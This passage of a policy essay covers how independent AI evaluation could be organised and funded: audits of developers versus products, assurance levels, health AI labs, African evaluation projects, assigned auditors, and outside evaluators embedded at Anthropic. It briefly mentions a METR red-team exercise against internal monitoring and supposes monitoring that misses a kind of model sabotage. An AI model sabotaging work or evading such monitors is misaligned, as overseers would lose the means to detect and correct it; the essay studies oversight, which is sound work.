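The threshold for a catastrophe can be very high. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has shown Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon made with AI, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. If a thousand shops each paid out £12,000 a month in wrong refunds, they would lose £144 million a year in total. That is far below the threshold, and it wouldn't count anyway because the loss would have none of those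 three causes.

### Should evaluators examine the developer or the product?

The Illinois law and the federal proposals all focus on frontier developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for that focus in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors to examine each developer as a whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

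They mainly argue that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while a version built for one customer has weaker safeguards. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous when an agent combines them. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

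Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers know how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface, and some internal information | Yes, in early pilots |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Parts of the systems' inner workings, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
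| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough of the systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards.

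The proposal covers more than catastrophes. Its four categories of risk are unintended behaviour, deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes unreliable performance, such as false medical information or faulty code.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work mainly for and on frontier developers will become good at answering only developers' questions. An employer or a school needs to know what happens when its own staff or pupils use a product, but it rarely has the information from the developer that a thorough test requires. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share that information, under security rules, with IVOs that test finished products.

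Each approach misses problems that the other would catch. An audit of the developer would never reveal that our shop had left an exception out of its returns policy. If the developer's staff were ignoring their own safety rules, we would never learn it from testing the refund agent.

The costs also differ greatly. If 10,000 shops each paid £9,470 for a test like our shop's, the total would be about £95 million, while there are few frontier developers to audit. It seems sensible to audit all of those developers, and to require outside tests of finished products only where mistakes could seriously hurt people, as in hiring or medicine. Both papers have authors who work for evaluation organisations, so neither group is neutral about how much evaluation is needed.

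### Health care's plan for its own laboratories

An industry can also set up its own testers, who should know its work better than a general laboratory would. In December 2023, Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues, including two federal health officials, proposed a national network of "health AI assurance laboratories" for American health care in the medical journal *JAMA*. Many hospitals lack the staff to test AI themselves, and a tool that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Shared laboratories could test each tool on data from several places and report how well it worked for different groups of patients.

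The Coalition for Health AI planned to certify the laboratories. Its members include hospitals, universities and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In October 2024 it published a draft certification framework that drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard.

By then, some Republicans in Congress had objected, fearing that large companies and hospitals with their own AI products would gain power over smaller competitors. Some start-ups shared this concern because a rival's laboratory might test their products.

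The federal government never required hospitals to use the laboratories, and in 2025 the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from the coalition. The coalition focused more on voluntary tools, including a standard summary card for AI products. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI.

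The critics objected more to who would run the laboratories than to testing itself. Laboratories without a conflict of interest are hard to find in medicine, because the organisations with enough patient data and expertise to test AI are often the ones developing it. Barring laboratories from testing competitors' products would help, but in a narrow field such as reading eye scans it might leave nobody qualified to do the testing.

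### Countries that depend on others

A country that wants to evaluate AI but has little computing power and no major developer has to rely on foreign companies and institutes. Besides the joint tests by government institutes, Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the resources it needed, such as computing power and access to models.

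| Projects | Who designed the evaluation | Who supplied computing power and model access | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) and SAfriSenti (opinions in tweets) | African teams | A foundation's grant for the first; university computers and paid cloud services for the second | High |
| InkubaLM (a small language model) | African company | Microsoft, through free credits | Partial |
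| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | Teams led by the African research community Masakhane | Companies such as OpenAI and Google, through short-term credits and grants | Partial |
| A critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in universities | African-led teams | Nobody, as neither project ran a model | Over their own analysis only |
| Kenya's part in two of the joint tests | The lead institutes, with some tasks from Kenya in the second | The lead institutes | None in the first, minimal in the second |
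| Studies of ultrasound scans and herbal medicine | Researchers in Spain and the United States | Institutions outside Africa | Not assessed |

In the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues found through public documents, African participants were highly independent only when they controlled both the design and the resources. This is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few to support a general rule, but no team in this sample that controlled only the design was more than partially independent.

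The cost of computers wasn't always the obstacle. Sunbird AI's study needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for it, but there is no record that they helped to design the study or analyse the results, and more computers wouldn't have given them a larger role.

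Free credits have a different drawback, which is that the evaluator depends on the company it is testing. Uhura's team tested OpenAI's models with credits from OpenAI, and several of its members worked for the company. The team published its results independently, but it would have had to stop testing if OpenAI had withdrawn access. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support. A team with this kind of support can publish a good benchmark and then be unable to run it on next year's models.

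National wealth doesn't seem to fully explain which institutes ran the models in the joint tests. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but neither has a recorded role in running them. Of the other institutes that didn't lead a test, Australia's ran its own tests in two of the three exercises, and those of France, South Korea and the EU did so in one each.

A country in Kenya's position could set conditions before joining another joint test. Adan and colleagues suggest written terms of access that last several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using the data and tools the country helped build. These rights would cost the lead institutes little. Direct access to models and computing power, which they also recommend, would cost more but would let the country rerun a test when a model changes.

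Even the best-funded institutes depend partly on others, since the British and American ones test unreleased models only with the developers' agreement. If that access ended, Britain could still test openly available models with its own staff and computers. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of computing power set aside for its work.

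## Paying for evaluation and keeping evaluators independent

A tester that depends on a company for fees or free computing credits has an incentive to keep that company happy, even if nobody asks for a change to a result. The incentive is stronger when the company can hire someone else next time.

### How choosing the tester can distort the result

Suppose a supplier wants to sell our shop a refund agent that wrongly grants 3% of late requests. (All figures for the shop and its suppliers are invented.) The shop accepts no more than 2%, so the supplier needs a report with at most five wrong refunds in 250 late requests. An honest laboratory has a 24% chance of getting that result by luck. If the supplier hires three honest laboratories, each testing the agent on its own cases, and shows the shop only the best report, the chance that this report meets the limit rises to 56%.

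A supplier's choice of tester can therefore mislead a buyer even when no tester is lenient. A lenient tester makes the problem worse because suppliers will send it more business.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are the best-known example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

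AI testing resembles the credit rating market in some ways. There are few frontier developers, so losing one client could badly hurt a specialist tester, and most buyers can't check the results themselves. But a top credit rating had legal value, since banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities. AI test results still have little legal force, so companies gain less by shopping for a favourable result. Companies will gain more if courts, insurers and government buyers start to rely on the results.

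Outsiders can also retest a released AI model within weeks, whereas investors had to wait for homeowners to stop paying their mortgages. This check doesn't work for unreleased models or for a company's internal records.

The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Having someone else pay them wouldn't have corrected these mistakes, and an independent AI evaluator with a bad test will still get the wrong answer.

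### Who could pay instead?

| Source of money | Working precedent | Mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the tested company | US drug-review fees | About $4.7 million for an application with clinical data in the year to September 2026 | The reviewer comes to depend on the industry |
| Public money, matched by industry | Health Effects Institute | The US environment agency and car makers both contribute, typically about half each | Either side can withdraw |
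| Compulsory pooled fund | US audit oversight board | Fees from listed companies and brokers supply most of a budget of about $400 million (2025) | The fund pays for inspecting auditors, not for audits |
| Trust | Meta's Oversight Board | $130 million at first, meant to last six years | Meta decides whether to add more |
| Buyers or insurers | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers pay for crash tests | Others benefit without paying |

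A drug company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review its drug, and the FDA can still reject it. The company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the fee creates much less pressure than a bank's payment to a rating agency. But fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines, and the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years. The fee covers only the review, so the company still runs and pays for its own trials.

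The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, has a similar limit. Listed companies fund the board according to their market value, and those worth less than $75 million pay nothing, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor hadn't collected enough evidence. It picks riskier audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. This precedent supports a compulsory fund for checking AI testers better than it supports one for the tests themselves.

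Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Its members have contracts with a trust funded by Meta, not with Meta itself, and separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. Meta therefore can't simply dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision. But the board isn't fully independent, because the trust needs more money from Meta every few years.

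Government and car makers fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the funders. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of disputed studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. It largely confirmed their findings, even though car makers had helped to pay for the work. The institute benefits from having two funders that often want different answers. An AI body funded jointly by government and developers might lack this advantage if both wanted systems released quickly.

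Relying only on government money avoids the conflict of interest with developers but makes taxpayers pay for risks that companies profit from. Government money can also be scarce. The American testing centre's annual budget is about a seventh of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, raised in six months of 2026. Philanthropic funding is unpredictable, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

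Insurers and buyers have the strongest interest in an accurate result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety usually buys its cars from dealers, so makers can't prepare special ones. When it introduced a harder crash test in 2012, only three of the first 11 luxury cars did acceptably well. But buyers have a reason to let others pay for testing. Fifty shops could share a £9,470 test of the same refund agent for about £190 each, but each would save money if the other 49 paid for it. Credit rating agencies had the same problem. They first sold their ratings to investors, then started charging borrowers around 1970, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share a report.

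### An experiment with assigned auditors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative on 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

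Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, when the true figure was 59%. Assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

This is probably the most useful evidence on the question, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the pool or the repeat measurements mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of an AI tutor's explanations, so people testing AI systems have more room for honest disagreement.

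### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In September 2026, Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a similar system for the United States. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, make four recommendations:

- create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms;
- accredit auditors against minimum standards;
- use industry fees to give new auditing firms a steady source of money;
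- let the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits.

A developer would pay the clearinghouse, which would choose the auditor. In our example, the supplier could no longer hire three laboratories and disclose only one of their reports.

The proposal's main weakness seems to be that the fee is opt-in. A careful company could join and receive a critical report, while a careless one stayed out and had no report. Buyers would have to treat a missing report as a bad sign. Brundage and colleagues suggest encouraging this by writing audit requirements into government purchasing.

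Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors should do the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body that decides who may audit and whom they audit. A government that wanted to protect or punish a developer could put pressure on the clearinghouse too.

### A compulsory fund with competing testers

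Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory and splitting the clearinghouse's jobs between two bodies. One would approve IVOs. The other, a separately governed fund administrator, would collect the fees, assign the tests and pay for them, but wouldn't see the findings. Companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the work required.

Testers would compete by submitting a plan that sets out their methods, staff and price. For the AI tutor from the previous section, the invented bids might look like this:

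| Bidder | Plan | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 fractions problems, with teachers checking the marks | £70,000 | Qualifies |
| B | The same, plus a trial in two schools | £90,000 | Qualifies |
| C | 200 problems, with no teacher on the team | £25,000 | Rejected |

The selection committee rejects C for lack of expertise before comparing prices. It then chooses between A and B based on price, the quality of their past work, and whose turn it is. The education company can object to A because its director used to work for a competitor, but not because A is strict.

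If A wins, it receives the £70,000 in stages: after it collects the data, after it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and after it submits the final report. It must use certified evaluators and follow its plan, or justify any changes. It gets the same amount whether the tutor explains 1% or 9% of the problems wrongly. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more failures, which could tempt a tester to exaggerate.

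Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and investigations that neither the companies nor the original tester could block. Other parts would pay for shared methods, new testers, public reporting and administration.

The plan has more safeguards than the clearinghouse, but it needs a law and several new institutions. It could also be slow, because leading developers release a model about every two months and a full round of bidding could take much of that time. To save time, the administrator could agree prices with approved testers in advance and then assign urgent work by rotation.

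### Evaluators inside the companies

The industry has started with an arrangement in which developers control the funding. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

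Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition.

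Accenture's advantage over a small specialist is that it could afford to lose the contract. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue. The harder conflict of interest is that Accenture helps clients use AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales.

In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some evidence about its safety work could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. With this access, evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. They can also watch a model during training and talk to staff, which someone who tests only the finished model can't do.

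METR's record supports part of this argument. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR announced the findings of both exercises, so a company's cooperation doesn't always lead to a flattering report.

### The dispute over publication

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes). In an earlier report on four developers, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control.

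Redacting an evaluator's findings can have nearly the same effect as vetoing their publication. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses one kind of sabotage. The company has a good reason to hide how the sabotage works, since an attacker might copy it. If it could also hide how often the monitoring failed, readers would get only a vague warning.

A reasonable rule would let the company propose redactions and a neutral arbitrator decide any that the evaluator disputes. The report should give the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the conclusion depends on hidden evidence. METR already does some of this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence.

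### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* mainly criticises treating evaluators' access as evidence in itself. An evaluator with a staff badge could read documents for months and still not know how often a safeguard fails, because measuring that takes a well-designed test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said similarly of METR's access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

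The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. This seems a fair concern about the arrangements so far, which all focus on frontier developers.

Evaluators inside a company also have little power of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Given the weaknesses METR has found, Gyges goes too far in concluding that it is no meaningful check, but a check that the company can end isn't enough on its own.

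The White House has so far left these arrangements voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same basic conflict of interest as credit ratings had before 2008.

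### Rules against conflicts of interest

Changing who pays doesn't remove every conflict, so an evaluation body also needs rules for its staff and its other business.

| Conflict | Rule | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator or close relative owns shares in the tested company | Recusal: that person takes no part | Friends and former colleagues |
| The tester also sells advice to the company | No consulting or repair work for companies it tests | Hopes of consulting work later |
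| Staff move between the tester and the company | A waiting period in both directions | The rule leaves fewer qualified people |
| The company dislikes the findings | A right to publish, agreed before the test | Heavy redaction |
| The company's staff donate to the tester | Yearly disclosure of the share of income | Readers still have to judge the effect |

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, so it could lose more than the audit fee by upsetting the client. Congress later barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. For the same reason, a laboratory that finds a fault in our refund agent shouldn't also sell the shop the repair.

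Donations and free credits can create a conflict of interest even without a contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the non-profit evaluator received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. The donations had no conditions, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, but more than a third of its revenue still came from people at two companies it might evaluate. Publishing the figures lets readers take them into account.

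According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for them. Few non-profits could easily have found that much elsewhere. A reserve like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose would be a better source.

Ties within the small professional circle of evaluators and developers are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy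 and Technology's warning about an intellectual "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share ideas about which risks matter.

Recusal can't solve this, because a rule against knowing anyone at a frontier developer would exclude many of the best testers. It seems more practical to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and publish their disagreements, as the open letter recommends. A team testing the tutor should include teachers, who may notice problems that AI researchers would miss. Markers can also work without knowing whose product they are marking.

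### Would compulsory fees hurt small companies?

A flat fee would take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Suppose a fund needs £10 million a year from five large developers with AI revenue of £10 billion each and 995 small companies with £1 million each. Every company would pay £10,000, which is 1% of a small company's revenue and 0.0001% of a large developer's AI revenue.

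If companies paid in proportion to revenue, each small company would owe about £196 and each large developer about £1.96 million. The fund could exempt all 995 small companies and lose only 2% of its income. In the US, the PCAOB already exempts the smallest listed companies from its fee, and the FDA can waive a small company's fee for its first drug application.

An exemption for small companies should cover the fee but not the test, because a two-person company can sell a dangerous medical product. They would still have to spend time answering questions and preparing records, which might cost them more than the fee. That is another reason to require outside tests only for products that could do serious harm.

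If five developers provide 98% of a fund's money, they will probably also lobby over its budget. The law should therefore set the fee formula, so that the administrator doesn't have to negotiate with them every year.

### Would assigned evaluators know enough?

A company that chooses its own tester can look for one that understands its product, while an administrator who assigns testers might send a cybersecurity firm to test an AI tutor. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce the risk of a poor match by approving each IVO only for particular kinds of work and letting specialists bid together. The company could also challenge a tester that lacked a relevant qualification.

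These rules work only if there are enough qualified testers. If just three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and two have to recuse themselves, the administrator has only one left to choose. In such narrow fields, it may be better to accept a tester with a disclosed conflict and pay a second team to repeat part of the work than to use an independent tester who can't tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.
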